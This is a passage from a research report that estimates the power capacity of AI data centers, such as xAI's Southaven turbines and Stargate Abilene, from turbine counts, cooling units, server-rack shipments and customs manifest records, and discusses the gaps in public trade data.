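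Securities and Exchange Commission filings connected the field to Solaris Energy Infrastructure, which leases turbines and had formed a joint venture with xAI. As a listed company, Solaris has to tell investors about large customers. The SemiAnalysis report *xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) used its disclosures to calculate that xAI accounted for 67 percent of a 1,700 MW order book, or about 1,140 MW. About 240 MW of that was at Colossus 1, and the joint venture would own the other 900 MW. Solaris expected to have more than 1.1 GW running for xAI by the second quarter of 2027.

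The lessor's figures establish scale and intent, but they are weak evidence of how many turbines were on site on a given day. Solaris was also renting capacity from third parties, and xAI could use other suppliers. By July 2026, Southaven alone had more capacity than Solaris had planned for all of xAI a year later.

State emails identified the turbine models. The Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality's *Determination on Portable Gas-Fired Combustion Turbines* (2025) classified the turbines as "mobile" because they would stay on trailers, and "temporary" because each would remain for less than 12 months. xAI therefore did not need an air permit, so there was no public application listing its equipment. The regulator instead asked xAI's consultant for updates by email, and the NAACP obtained the emails through public-records requests.

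In those emails, the consultant described a plan for 17 turbines on September 6, 2025, and added an eighteenth a few days later. According to a later email, all 18 were already on the site by August 29. They were ten TM2500s, seven SMT-130s and one M35.

Photographs from a flight on October 31 confirmed the 18 turbines. The exhaust stacks helped identify the models, since they are round on the SMT-130 and rectangular on the TM2500. A thermal camera on the same flight showed at least nine turbines running. In late January 2026 the site had 27 turbines, and thermal drone images in *'A different set of rules'*, by the nonprofit newsroom Floodlight, showed 15 running. Not all of the idle machines were spares. In December the consultant had told the state that the newest nine would not run until crews had fitted their pollution controls.

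Turbine counts from regulators, satellites and a lawsuit followed. Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* reports that the state's count rose from 46 in May 2026 to 69 in July. The state had approved a separate, permanent plant of 41 turbines on March 10, according to Mississippi Free Press' *Mississippi Permit Board Grants xAI's Request for 41 Southaven Gas Turbines*. The table's 2025 estimate of 460 MW comes from SemiAnalysis, and the breakdown by model comes from Tom's Hardware's *xAI's new gas turbine facility gets halfway*.

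| Date | Site | Turbines | Capacity, MW | Average, MW | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 12, 2024 | Memphis | At least 16 | 105 | 6.6 | House Energy and Commerce Democrats |
| April 2025 | Memphis | 35 | 422 | 12 | Bisnow |
| Late August 2025 | Southaven | 18 | 354 or 400.5 | 20 or 22 | NAACP |
| September 2025 | Both | 12 of about 16 MW and 7 above 35 MW | 460 | 24 | Ontiveros and colleagues, Tom's Hardware |
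| Early 2026 | Southaven | 27 | At least 495 | 18 | NAACP |
| March 10, 2026 | Southaven, permit only | 41 permanent | About 1,200 | 29 | Mississippi Free Press, Cleanview |
| Spring 2026 | Southaven | 46 temporary | About 1,000 | 22 | Scientific American, Cleanview |
| Mid-May 2026 | Southaven | About 59 temporary | About 1,300 | 22 | Cleanview |
| June 2026 | Southaven | At least 60 temporary | At least 1,445 | 24 | House Energy and Commerce Democrats |
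| July 2026 | Southaven | 69 temporary | About 1,775 | 26 | Scientific American |

The capacity for the 46 turbines adds Cleanview's figure of about 500 MW for 19 new units to the earlier 495 MW.

### Where the figures disagree

The consultant gave the state two sets of ratings for the 18 turbines of August 2025. The first set used 16.5 MW for an SMT-130, 25 MW for a TM2500 and 35 MW for the M35, for a total of 400.5 MW across the 18 turbines. Later figures gave at least 354 MW for the same machines and 495 MW for all 27. If the M35 stayed at 35 MW, those totals imply about 14 MW per SMT-130 and 22 MW per TM2500. The consultant may have switched from standard ratings to local ones, but the notice does not confirm this.

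The 27 turbines would total 566 MW with the first set of ratings and about 710 MW with GE Vernova's current rating of 36.9 MW for each TM2500. The choice of ratings could therefore change an analyst's estimate by about 25 percent, even if the analyst knew the exact number and model of every machine.

The 460 MW estimate doesn't fit the state emails. Tom's Hardware lists 12 SMT-130s in Memphis and seven Titan 350s in Southaven, but the emails list no Titan 350s among the temporary turbines. Southaven did have seven SMT-130s, so analysts may have recognized the maker and mistaken the smaller model for the larger one. That would have added roughly 150 MW to the estimate. The estimate also left out the ten TM2500s and the M35. With 198 MW from the 12 turbines in Memphis, the two sites probably had 550 to 600 MW when the estimate came out, so it was too low overall. The satellite image behind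 it may have been several weeks old.

Most of the 2026 counts can be reconciled by date. Court filings cited by the House Democrats put 27 turbines in Southaven on March 24, 57 by May 9 and 60 in June. The state's count of 46 was probably correct for a day in April or early May, when the number was rising quickly. Cleanview counted 59 in a satellite image from May 13, two more than the court filings imply, which is a small error for this method. In mid-July, *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 59, based on regulators' emails that were seen by Reuters and probably predated the last arrivals. The headline compares this count with the 27 xAI gave in January, which was accurate at the time.

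The dates in the House Democrats' letter look wrong. It says turbines arrived in Memphis between June 2025 and March 2026 until there were 35, but the aerial photographs already showed 35 in April 2025. By May 2026, Cleanview could see only 12 in Memphis. A lawyer quoted in Scientific American observed that the Memphis turbines disappeared at about the time similar ones appeared in Mississippi. Some may be the same machines, in which case adding the peaks for each site would count them twice.

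The increase from 1,445 to 1,775 MW implies that the last nine turbines averaged almost 37 MW. That is plausible for a Titan 350 or a current TM2500 at its standard rating, but too high for most of the earlier fleet. Without a list of models, it's impossible to tell whether xAI brought in larger machines or someone changed the ratings.

### Since July 2026

The permitted plant will replace the temporary fleet with separate equipment. According to Cleanview, it will have 17 Titan 130s (the stationary version of the SMT-130), 16 Titan 350s and eight PE6000s. At 16.5, 35 and 50 MW each, these add up to 1,240 MW, close to the 1.2 GW in the permit. Including the 1,775 MW of temporary turbines would bring the total to about 3 GW and overstate the site's planned capacity.

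None of the permanent turbines was in place in mid-May, and at least 27 were under construction in July. News From The States' *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* reports that on July 30 the state agreed to a timetable for retiring the temporary turbines, under which 13 could stay past their 12-month limit. The company told the Memphis Flyer that removals could begin in August and that all 69 would be gone by July 2027.

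In early November, *Elon Musk's xAI installs eight converted jet engines* (Tom's Hardware) reported the first identifiable part of the permanent plant. The eight machines are probably the PE6000s, which ProEnergy builds from used aircraft engines, and they would add about 400 MW. *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the state's permit board upheld its approval of all 41 turbines after a hearing on November 9 and 10.

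The site's total in early December is therefore uncertain. If every temporary turbine were still there, the total would be about 2,175 MW. The retirements should have lowered it, but the size of the reduction depends on which models left first.

### Why a bare count misleads

The average capacity of the turbines in the table rose from about 7 MW in June 2024 to about 29 MW in the permanent plant. An analyst who applied the 6.6 MW average of the first Memphis turbines to the 69 turbines of July 2026 would estimate about 450 MW, a quarter of the reported capacity. Applying the permanent plant's average to the 16 turbines of 2024 would give about 470 MW instead of 105 MW.

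The average didn't rise steadily, so extrapolating a trend would not have worked either. It fell over the winter of 2025–26 because seven of the nine new turbines were SMT-130s, among the smallest on the site.

SpaceX's Texas filing shows more clearly why turbine counts are a poor guide to capacity. It covers 35 temporary turbines, the same number as in Memphis in April 2025, but they total 748 MW rather than 422 MW. Eight GE Vernova 7E turbines producing about 708 MW would later replace them, which would cut the number of turbines by about three-quarters but capacity by only about 5 percent. SpaceX has not disclosed what the plant will power, although the filing gives an industry code for data processing. The temporary models include SMT-130s and TM2500s, so some could be Southaven turbines moving to a third site.

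The IT power a site can support is also lower than its turbine capacity. If the 1,775 MW at Southaven already reflects local conditions and a tenth of it is held in reserve, about 1,600 MW is usable. If it is a sum of standard ratings, usable power falls below 1,400 MW on a hot afternoon. Dividing by Epoch AI's ratio of 1.4 for a company like xAI, the turbines could support 1,000 to 1,150 MW of IT power. This is an upper estimate because it assumes that every turbine outside the reserve is ready to run, and turbines usually start operating some time after delivery.

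### The power plant from overseas

In early July 2025, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said on a podcast that xAI was buying a power plant overseas and shipping it to the United States. Musk confirmed this in a post but did not give the plant's type, size or country, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms xAI is buying an overseas power plant*. Tom's Hardware guessed that it was a combined-cycle gas plant, because a solar farm would need too much land and a nuclear plant would take too long.

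No public report appears to have traced the plant to a shipment or a site in the 17 months since. The equipment at Southaven does not clearly match it. The temporary turbines there are portable, and some may have been used abroad before, but they are a mix of rented and purchased machines rather than a relocated plant. The permanent turbines come from Solar and ProEnergy, which both manufacture in the United States.

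A later order is a better candidate. In late 2025 Musk confirmed that xAI had ordered five large gas turbines from Doosan Enerbility, a South Korean manufacturer. Their combined capacity is 1,900 MW, more than that of all 69 temporary turbines at Southaven. This is near the top of the 1,400 to 1,960 MW range that Tom's Hardware had calculated for a data center with a million AI chips. But new turbines are not an existing power plant, and the order became public months after Musk's post. xAI may have changed its plan, or the two purchases may be unrelated.

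Musk has also bought APR Energy, which owns more than 1 GW of trailer-mounted gas and diesel turbines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk spent estimated $1 billion on an energy company*. Fleets like this move between countries, so some of the turbines could reach Memphis by sea. The purchase alone doesn't show that any did, and neither does a separate SpaceX agreement in April 2026 to buy mobile turbines for about $2 billion, some of which xAI may already have been renting.

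Customs records are the obvious place to look for the missing plant. A search would cover the two tariff codes for gas turbines and generating sets, and the names SpaceX, Solaris, MZX Tech (which owns the Southaven site) and CTC Property (which holds the Memphis permit). A relocated combined-cycle plant would also need boilers, a steam turbine and large transformers, and moving them inland would require barges or superload permits. Finding no records would not prove the plant stayed abroad, but the plant adds nothing to an estimate of xAI's capacity while its size, shipment and site are all unknown.

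## Tracing cooling units and server racks

Cooling units and server racks are harder to trace than the turbines in Southaven, which anyone passing the field could count. Most of them travel on ordinary trucks, which need no superload permit and rarely interest local reporters. They also come from many factories, so a search by maker returns thousands of shipments to hospitals, offices and factories. After delivery, most large cooling units stand outdoors, where satellites can photograph them. Racks go into a closed hall, so the evidence for them comes mainly from trade statistics and what companies choose to disclose.

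### Cooling equipment and where it comes from

A chiller cools water with a compressor, much as an air conditioner cools air. A dry cooler has no compressor and only blows outdoor air over coils carrying warm water, so it can't cool the water below the outdoor temperature. A coolant distribution unit (CDU) is an indoor cabinet with pumps and a heat exchanger that transfers heat from the racks' liquid coolant to the building's water loop.

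| Equipment | Some makers and factory locations | Usual place on site |
|---|---|---|
| Chiller | Trane (Colorado, Wisconsin), Daikin Applied (Virginia), Carrier (North Carolina), Airedale (Virginia, England) | Beside the hall or on its roof |
| Dry cooler | Güntner (Germany, Mexico) | Beside the hall or on its roof |
| CDU | Vertiv (Mexico, Italy, China), Motivair (New York), Delta Electronics (Taiwan, Thailand) | Indoors, near the racks or inside them |

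Units from Europe and Asia, such as an Airedale chiller from England or a Delta CDU from Thailand, are the most likely to appear in American ship records. Equipment from Mexico normally crosses the border by truck, and an American-made chiller has no import record. A maker with factories in several countries can also fill one order from two of them, and the ship records would then show only part of the delivery.

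Some new sites may not need chillers. Nvidia says its newest rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, accepts cooling water at 45°C. Outdoor air is cooler than that almost everywhere, so dry coolers can cool the water without chillers. A researcher who searches only for "chiller" would miss these sites, so the search should also include "dry cooler", "heat exchanger" and "CDU".

### From refrigeration tons to megawatts

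American makers often give cooling capacity in refrigeration tons. One ton is 3.517 kW of heat, the rate that would melt a short ton of ice in a day. The conversion is:

Cooling capacity in MW = tons × 3.517 ÷ 1,000

A 500-ton chiller therefore removes about 1.76 MW of heat. Such a chiller probably weighs between ten and twenty tons, so "ton" in a cargo description could refer to either cooling capacity or weight.

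In its document for the GB300 NVL72, a widely sold Nvidia rack, the server maker HPE rates the matching CDU at 1.3 MW, or about 370 tons of cooling, and allows at most eight racks per CDU. Each rack normally draws up to 132 kW, so eight draw up to 1,056 kW. At their short-term peak of about 155 kW each, the eight draw about 1,240 kW, slightly less than the CDU's capacity.

If a bill of lading lists ten of these CDUs, their combined rating is 13 MW of cooling, but they serve at most 80 racks, which normally draw 10.6 MW. If some CDUs are spares, the number of racks is lower. The number also depends on the rack model. For a different Nvidia rack, the GB200 NVL4, HPE allows only four racks per CDU. Ten CDUs would mean 40 racks, though the total number of GPUs would hardly change because each of those racks can hold 136 GPUs instead of 72.

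Capacity also differs greatly between CDUs. Supermicro, another server maker, offers a 250 kW model that fits inside a rack and a 1.8 MW model that stands in the row beside the racks. The smaller model can arrive installed in its rack, with no shipping record of its own. Adding CDU capacity to chiller capacity would count the same heat twice, since it passes through both in turn.

Cooling tower capacity is measured in tower tons of 4.396 kW, which are larger than ordinary refrigeration tons. A permit for the Google building in Omaha gave a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. Epoch AI used the industry rule of three gallons per minute per tower ton, which gives the towers a capacity of 48,160 tons, or about 212 MW. Using the ordinary refrigeration ton would give 169 MW, which is a fifth too low.

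### Confirming a unit once it stands outdoors

Satellite images can confirm deliveries of cooling equipment that can only be inferred from customs records. Chillers, dry coolers and cooling towers usually appear as rectangular units with fans on top. Epoch AI identifies the type of unit, counts the units and their fans, and estimates each unit's capacity with a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of products. Counting the fans reliably requires a resolution of 30 cm per pixel or better. Each chiller at Stargate Abilene has 24 fans.

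The estimate of IT power then follows from a simple formula:

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Cooling systems are sized to remove heat from other equipment as well as IT equipment, so their capacity falls between IT power and facility power. An observer can therefore estimate a range for IT power without knowing the exact cooling overhead. Sixty 2 MW chillers can remove 120 MW of heat. At a site with a facility-to-IT power ratio of 1.4, that means between 86 and 120 MW of IT power, or less if some of the chillers are spares.

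In theory, a unit's real capacity could be half or twice what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. In practice, the model's results have been much closer, at 77 to 118 percent of the other estimates Epoch AI had for comparison, although Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on those same cases. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

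Mistaking the type of unit causes much larger errors. Epoch AI first mistook the equipment at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. The units were air-cooled condensers, which remove much less heat for their size. A bill of lading or a manufacturer's announcement that named the product would have prevented the mistake, so delivery records and satellite estimates can correct each other. The satellite method also fails at Amazon's standard data centers, which have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

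Images taken on different dates also show roughly when the units arrived, even without shipping documents. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, the fourth building had a finished roof on September 26, 2025, and about 80 percent of its chillers on January 15, 2026. Most of those chillers were probably installed in the 16 weeks between those dates.

### The journey from chip to hall

The route of an AI server rack usually begins in Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of Nvidia's GPUs. In a step called packaging, TSMC or a partner joins the bare chips to stacks of fast memory, much of it from South Korea. Contract manufacturers mount the packaged chips on circuit boards and build the boards into trays, flat servers that slide into a rack. Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron and other companies then assemble the racks in Taiwan, Mexico or the United States.

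A chip can therefore cross several borders in different forms. It may leave Taiwan on a board, enter Mexico as a computer part and reach Texas inside a finished rack. If final assembly happens in the United States, the imports are boards and trays, and the complete rack never passes through customs.

Supermicro says its factory staff assemble and cable each rack, run it under load to find faults, label it and crate it. A truck with air suspension then takes it to the customer. Lenovo also tests its liquid-cooled racks before shipment so that the customer can install them directly, and fills them with pressurized nitrogen for the journey. Technicians add the coolant on site.

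A complete rack is too tall to stand upright in the hold of a passenger aircraft, so racks sent by air normally need a cargo plane. A single server can be small enough to fit. NVIDIA lists its DGX B300, a server with eight GPUs, at 208 kg packaged, in a box about 107 cm high, which fits in a passenger aircraft's hold.

Weight can show whether a shipment of "racks" contains any computers. The empty frame of Lenovo's GB300 NVL72 weighs 185 kg, while HPE lists the full rack with its coolant at 3,300 pounds, about 1,500 kg. A ship record for 100 racks weighing 20 tonnes in total almost certainly describes empty frames.

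### How many racks and trucks 100 MW needs

HPE's GB300 NVL72 holds 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors and draws 132 kW. Lenovo gives 135 kW for its version, with the same peak of 155 kW. Dividing 100 MW by 132 kW gives 758 racks, but this is too many because some of the IT power goes to network switches and storage outside the racks. Epoch AI multiplies server power by 1.14 to allow for them:

Racks = IT power ÷ (power per rack × 1.14)

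For 100 MW, the result is about 665 racks with some 48,000 GPUs.

The number of truckloads is less certain, because no maker publishes a standard load. The 80,000-pound limit for ordinary trucks leaves about 45,000 pounds for cargo. If the crate adds 500 pounds, each crated rack weighs 3,800 pounds and a truck can carry 11. The 665 racks would then need 61 truckloads, plus more for the network equipment, storage and cables. If the hauler takes only six racks at a time, the racks would need 111 truckloads.

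A hauler has good reason to send smaller loads, because a full truck would carry roughly $40 million of hardware. Epoch AI puts the cost of servers and networking at $26 billion per gigawatt, so the equipment for 100 MW costs $2.6 billion, divided among 61 full trucks. The racks for 100 MW together weigh about 1,000 tonnes, as much as four transformers like the one that crossed Maryland.

It takes far fewer of the newest racks to use the same 100 MW. NVIDIA says Vera Rubin NVL72 is in full production, so it should make up a growing share of deliveries.

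| Rack | GPUs | Power per rack | Loaded weight | Racks for 100 MW of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 NVL72 | 72 | 132 to 135 kW | 3,300 lb | About 650 to 665 |
| GB200 NVL4 | Up to 136 | Not stated | 4,161 lb | Unknown |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 227 to 240 kW | Not stated | About 365 to 385 |

The two Vera Rubin power figures are the cooling load in Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* and the maximum power in GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*. Supermicro also sells the racks in groups of 16 with a power budget of 5 MW. At that rate, 100 MW would supply only 320 racks, fewer than the table gives, probably because the 5 MW includes cooling. Sixteen racks at 227 kW need 4.1 MW of IT power with the 1.14 allowance, and a facility ratio of 1.2 brings the total to almost exactly 5 MW.

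A rack count without a model name is a weak basis for estimating power use. An observer who saw 400 crates and assumed each held a GB300 rack would calculate 60 MW, but 400 Vera Rubin racks would use over 100 MW.

### Evidence that racks have arrived

Customs records and road notices rarely reveal server racks, so an outsider has to rely on less direct evidence, only some of which can be tied to a particular site.

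| Evidence | What it can identify | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Import totals | Country of origin, sometimes the state of destination | Includes ordinary computers |
| Server makers' sales reports | Maker, sometimes the customer | Usually no site |
| Operators' statements | Often a named site | "Delivered" and "operational" have no fixed meaning |
| Photographs | Rack model, sometimes the building's owner | Few racks in view |
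| Lease start dates | Sometimes a building | The hall may still be empty |

#### Import totals

USITC's DataWeb gives the value and quantity of US computer imports by month and country of origin. Complete servers mostly fall under HS code 8471.50 and boards under 8473.30. The average value per unit helps distinguish AI servers from ordinary ones. insideHPC's *64,000 Nvidia GB200s for Stargate AI Data Center in Texas* (2025) puts the price of a GB200, a module with two GPUs and a CPU, at $60,000 to $70,000. A GB200 NVL72 rack contains 36 of them, so the modules alone cost more than $2 million. If the value of imports from one country rises much faster than the quantity, AI servers are a likely cause.

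Converting import totals to megawatts is unreliable. The Coalition for a Prosperous America counted nearly $580 billion of imported computing hardware for data centers in 2025. At $26 billion per gigawatt, that would equip about 22 GW in one year, more than the 15.7 GW at all 99 sites in Epoch AI's database in July 2026. Part of the gap comes from sites missing from the database, but the import figure also includes non-AI servers and may count some chips twice, first on a board from Taiwan and again in a rack from Mexico.

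The country of origin can mislead too. Customs law bases origin on where a product took its essential form, so a rack that arrives from Mexico may count as Taiwanese. The Census Bureau also publishes imports by state of destination, but a jump in Texas could equally reflect deliveries to Abilene, to a dozen other Texas sites or to a distributor's warehouse.

#### Server makers' reports

Taiwan's listed companies, including Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, must publish each month's revenue by the tenth of the following month. These reports are among the earliest signs that rack production is rising or has stalled. But they cover customers worldwide, and a company may record a sale weeks before the rack reaches its data hall.

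Makers sometimes name a customer when they have a milestone to advertise. In July 2025, Dell announced that it was the first company to ship the GB300 NVL72 and that the customer was CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing. Dell could make this claim without saying how many racks it had shipped, because one was enough to be first. One GB300 rack adds only about 0.15 MW of IT power.

Tracing only one manufacturer's deliveries can also miss much of a site's equipment. Dell and Supermicro each supplied about half of the server racks for xAI's first cluster in Memphis, so a researcher with complete records from just one of them would have found only about half of the racks.

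#### Photographs

ServeTheHome's *Dell and CoreWeave Show Off First NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 Rack* used a picture of the same CoreWeave delivery to identify the Dell model, the PowerEdge XE9712, and a Vertiv CDU at the bottom of the rack. It also identified an "EVO" logo used by Switch, which runs data centers for other businesses. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's newest top-tier AI supercomputers deployed for the first time* confirmed from CoreWeave's own account that Switch was the host. Switch has campuses in several states, so the logo showed who owned the building but not where it was.

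Counting the trays in a photograph of a rack can show how many GPUs it holds. An NVL72 rack has 18 compute trays and nine switch trays, which connect the GPUs to each other. The NVL4 rack uses the same frame but can hold 34 compute trays. Both have four GPUs per compute tray, so the totals are 72 and 136. A publicity photograph usually shows a few racks at most, so it is little evidence of whether there are hundreds more.

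#### Operators' statements

Statements from operators are the best public evidence for racks at a named site, and Abilene has an unusually good series. OpenAI said Oracle, which owns the chips there, began delivering the first GB200 racks in June 2025. A satellite image from June 28 is consistent with this, since the first building had its chillers and looked nearly finished. The indoor work for the tenant was due to continue until September, so a completion date in a building permit would have been a poor guide to when racks began arriving.

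On April 22, 2026, Oracle said that 200 MW was operational in Abilene, which matches two buildings at 103 MW each. On September 10, an Oracle executive told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, or 618 MW, to the customer. Epoch AI takes "delivered" to mean that the chips were installed and ready to use, because Oracle supplies chips rather than buildings. That reading is reasonable, but it shows only that the fifth and sixth buildings were ready by September 10, not when they became ready. Oracle gave no date for the last two. Epoch AI estimates that they were running by November 1, based on the pace of construction at an earlier building.

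Press reports of planned deliveries are much weaker evidence. In March 2025, insideHPC relayed a Bloomberg report that Abilene would receive 16,000 GB200s (32,000 GPUs, at two each) within six months and 64,000 (128,000 GPUs) by the end of 2026. Epoch AI estimates about 50,000 GPUs per building, which gives 50,000 by late September 2025 and 300,000 a year later. The report was right about when the first large group would arrive, but its total was far too low. Epoch AI inferred its numbers mainly from power, so they are not a count of deliveries either.

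The name "GB200" is also ambiguous. Epoch AI finds that people in the industry who speak of 50,000 GB200 chips usually mean 50,000 GPUs, not 50,000 modules with two GPUs each. Misreading the term makes the GPU count wrong by a factor of two, so an observer should check the count against the building's power.

Abilene also shows how little traffic the racks cause. About 300,000 GPUs would fill some 4,200 NVL72 racks, which would take about 380 trucks carrying 11 racks each. That would be roughly six trucks a week between June 2025 and September 2026, on roads already busy with construction traffic.

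#### Lease start dates

Companies that rent data centers report in their financial filings how much they owe on leases that have not yet started. Under American accounting rules, a lease starts when the owner makes the space available to the tenant. The start date shows when a hall was ready to receive racks, but the racks may follow weeks or months later. A lease for the servers would be better evidence of when they arrived, because it starts when the equipment is available for use.

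Most large tenants report one total for all their sites. Landlords are often more specific because a single contract can make up most of their business. Applied Digital, for example, named CoreWeave as the tenant of its campus in Ellendale, North Dakota. A researcher can match a landlord's date for a named building with the increase in the tenant's leases that quarter, but the match is uncertain if the tenant opens several sites at once.

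### Dell servers on the way to Russia

Journalists have used shipment records to trace individual AI servers in at least one well-documented case. Lin, Srivastava and colleagues (2024) analyzed records compiled by two trade-tracking firms, ImportGenius and NBD, for the Bloomberg investigation *How Mumbai drugmaker is helping Putin get Nvidia AI chips*. The records showed that Shreya Life Sciences, an Indian pharmaceutical company, exported 1,111 Dell PowerEdge XE9680 servers to Russia between April and August 2024. The United States and the European Union restrict sales of these servers to Russia because of their possible military use.

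The model name doesn't show which chips a server contains, because Dell sells the XE9680 with processors from either Nvidia or AMD. The reporters had specifications for 998 of the servers, all with Nvidia's H100. Each server holds eight GPUs, so these contained 7,984 H100s. At 130 MW per 100,000 H100s, they would need a little over 10 MW, about as much as the smallest data center that satellites reliably detect uses.

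TechSpot reports an average price of $260,000 per server and a total of about $300 million. At that price, 1,111 servers come to $289 million, which rounds to the reported total. TechSpot names the recipients as two Russian trading companies, Main Chain Ltd. and I.S. LLC.

Several circumstances made the servers easy to find. They were shipped as separate machines with a model name, and the records listed individual shipments with quantities and company names. The exports were legal in India, so Shreya had less reason to disguise the goods than a smuggler would. The exporter also stood out because its sales of medicines to Russia totaled only about $22 million between January 2022 and August 2024, less than a tenth of the value of the servers it sent in five months.

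Few of these conditions hold for an American data center. Its racks rarely appear in public shipment records, and when a large server maker imports computers, the shipment looks ordinary.

Even in the Russian case, the records identified only the two trading companies and did not give the address of a data center. The buyers could have put all the servers in one hall or sold them to dozens of customers.

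## What the records miss

For an American data center, the trail often ends even sooner than it did for the Dell servers in Russia. A transformer made in Tennessee has no import record, the import record for a server that arrives by air isn't public, and the record for equipment that arrives by ship may omit the buyer's name. How much an observer can conclude from a search depends on which of these gaps applies.

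### Equipment made in the United States

Import records omit equipment made domestically, a gap that affects every kind of data-center equipment, from transformers to racks. The table lists some of the main American plants. Several makers are expanding. Siemens Energy, for example, has announced new production of transformers and gas turbines in Charlotte, North Carolina.

| Equipment | Some US plants |
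|---|---|
| Large power transformers | Hyosung (Memphis, Tennessee), HD Hyundai Electric (Montgomery, Alabama), Hitachi Energy (South Boston, Virginia), Prolec GE (Waukesha, Wisconsin), Virginia Transformer (Rincon, Georgia), Pennsylvania Transformer Technology (Canonsburg, Pennsylvania) |
| Gas turbines | GE Vernova (Greenville, South Carolina), Mitsubishi Power (Savannah, Georgia), Solar Turbines (San Diego, California), ProEnergy (Sedalia, Missouri) |
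| AI servers and racks | Foxconn (Houston, Texas), Wistron (Fort Worth, Texas), Supermicro (San Jose, California), Quanta (Fremont, California), HPE (Chippewa Falls, Wisconsin) |

The first sign of this gap is usually that an order placed with a company on the list has no matching import. The maker's name alone doesn't show where the equipment was built, because many of these companies also have factories abroad. GE Vernova builds large turbines in South Carolina, but the turbine parts for Homer City reportedly came from France.

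American factories also import components, which can mislead a researcher. A transformer plant may buy core steel, bushings (the insulators that carry the conductors through the tank wall) and tap changers from abroad. A record of 200 tonnes of transformer parts shipped to an address in Memphis is evidence that the plant there is busy, but it does not show where the finished transformers will go.

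Road permits fill much of this gap for the heaviest machines, because a transformer needs them whether it starts at a port or a factory. Air permits do the same for turbines. Racks from a Texas factory can reach a Texas data center in an ordinary truck without either permit, so the operator's own statements may be the only evidence.

### Air, truck and rail freight

The government collects manifests for goods that arrive by ship, air, truck and rail, but it publishes only the ship manifests. The omission of aircraft is partly due to a drafting mistake. In July 1996 Congress extended the disclosure rule to aircraft manifests to help trademark owners trace counterfeit goods. Three months later, a technical corrections bill was meant to replace the words "such manifest" with "a vessel manifest", but the July law had already changed that phrase. The US Code now contains the garbled phrase "vessel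 vessel or aircraft manifest".

Panjiva and ImportGenius asked for aircraft manifests and sued to get them. In *Panjiva, Inc. v. United States Customs and Border Protection* (FindLaw), a federal appeals court held in 2020 that the duty to disclose manifests covers only ships, even though the statute still mentions aircraft and airports. Congress never extended the duty to trucks or trains.

The effect varies greatly by country. The table gives Flaaen and colleagues' figures for the share of US import value, across all goods, that arrived by each mode of transport in 2019.

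| Country | Sea | Air | Land and other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 9% | 2% | 89% |
| Canada | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| Germany | 52% | 40% | 8% |
| China | 64% | 29% | 7% |
| Japan | 72% | 25% | 4% |

Trade in AI equipment has shifted toward routes that public records don't cover. *Trade in AI-Related Products* (Waugh, 2026) found that imports of these goods grew by 73 percent after 2023, while all other imports grew by 3 percent. Mexico and Taiwan account for about half of US trade in them. Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter* reports a bank's estimate that Taiwan supplied 36 percent of US server imports in the first half of 2026 and Mexico 34.5 percent, with Mexico ahead in the second quarter. China, which supplied 60 percent of American computer imports in 2017, was down to 2 percent.

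Many of the servers from Mexico probably began in Taiwan. Mexico imported $28.4 billion worth of Taiwanese servers, according to S&P Global (2026), part of a surge that raised its total imports from Taiwan by 146 percent in the year to June. Mexican customs records may therefore show a server twice, when it arrives from Taiwan and when it leaves for Texas, while the American records show nothing.

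Some racks do travel by sea. The Journal of Commerce (2026) reported in August that developers were sending server racks by container and the smallest, most valuable goods, such as chips, by air. Searching ship records for racks is therefore worthwhile, but it will miss any that came by air or across the Mexican border.

This gap can appear in official statistics as growth at an airport or land crossing that is missing from ship records. Laredo EDC's *international trade* has an undated list of one month's top imports at Laredo, the Texas border crossing, with computers in first place. Air-conditioning machines, power supplies and transformers, and electrical panels are also in the top ten. All of these go into data centers and into many other buildings, and the list doesn't include buyers or destinations.

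#### A bill to open the other manifests

The *Manifest Modernization Act of 2025*, a bipartisan Senate bill, would make the manifests of aircraft and land vehicles public too. A version of it became part of the Senate's amendments to the annual defense bill, according to *A Bipartisan Fix, 30 Years in the Making* (2026) from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that supports the change. The government would remove personal details such as passport numbers and home addresses before publishing the manifests, but would leave in business names and addresses.

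Railroads oppose the bill. *Railroads Oppose the Manifest Modernization Act* (2026), from their trade association, AAR, reports more than 75,000 thefts from railroads in 2025, with losses of over $200 million. According to AAR, criminal organizations already buy rail manifests from data brokers to find particular cars. This supports the fear of theft, but it also means thieves can get manifests even though they are not public. AAR expects the data to be free to everyone, while FDD expects it to be sold by subscription, as ship data is now.

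Theft is a more serious risk for servers than for transformers, because thieves can drive away with a truckload of racks but not a 250-tonne transformer.

In early October the House and Senate were still reconciling their versions of the defense bill, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The STAT Trade Times' *AfA urges Congress to pass cargo theft bill* (2026) shows that air-freight companies were still lobbying over the final text on November 11. If the manifest provision becomes law, researchers could for the first time see many servers arriving from Taiwan and Mexico. The provision would not cover trips within the United States, and companies could probably still ask to have their names withheld.

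### Withheld names

Importers can have their names withheld from ship records, along with any marks on the crates that identify them, according to the eCFR. The rest of the record stays public, including the ship, port, weight and description. A record of a 250-tonne transformer with no named buyer can therefore support a national count of imported transformers, but not a claim about a particular site.

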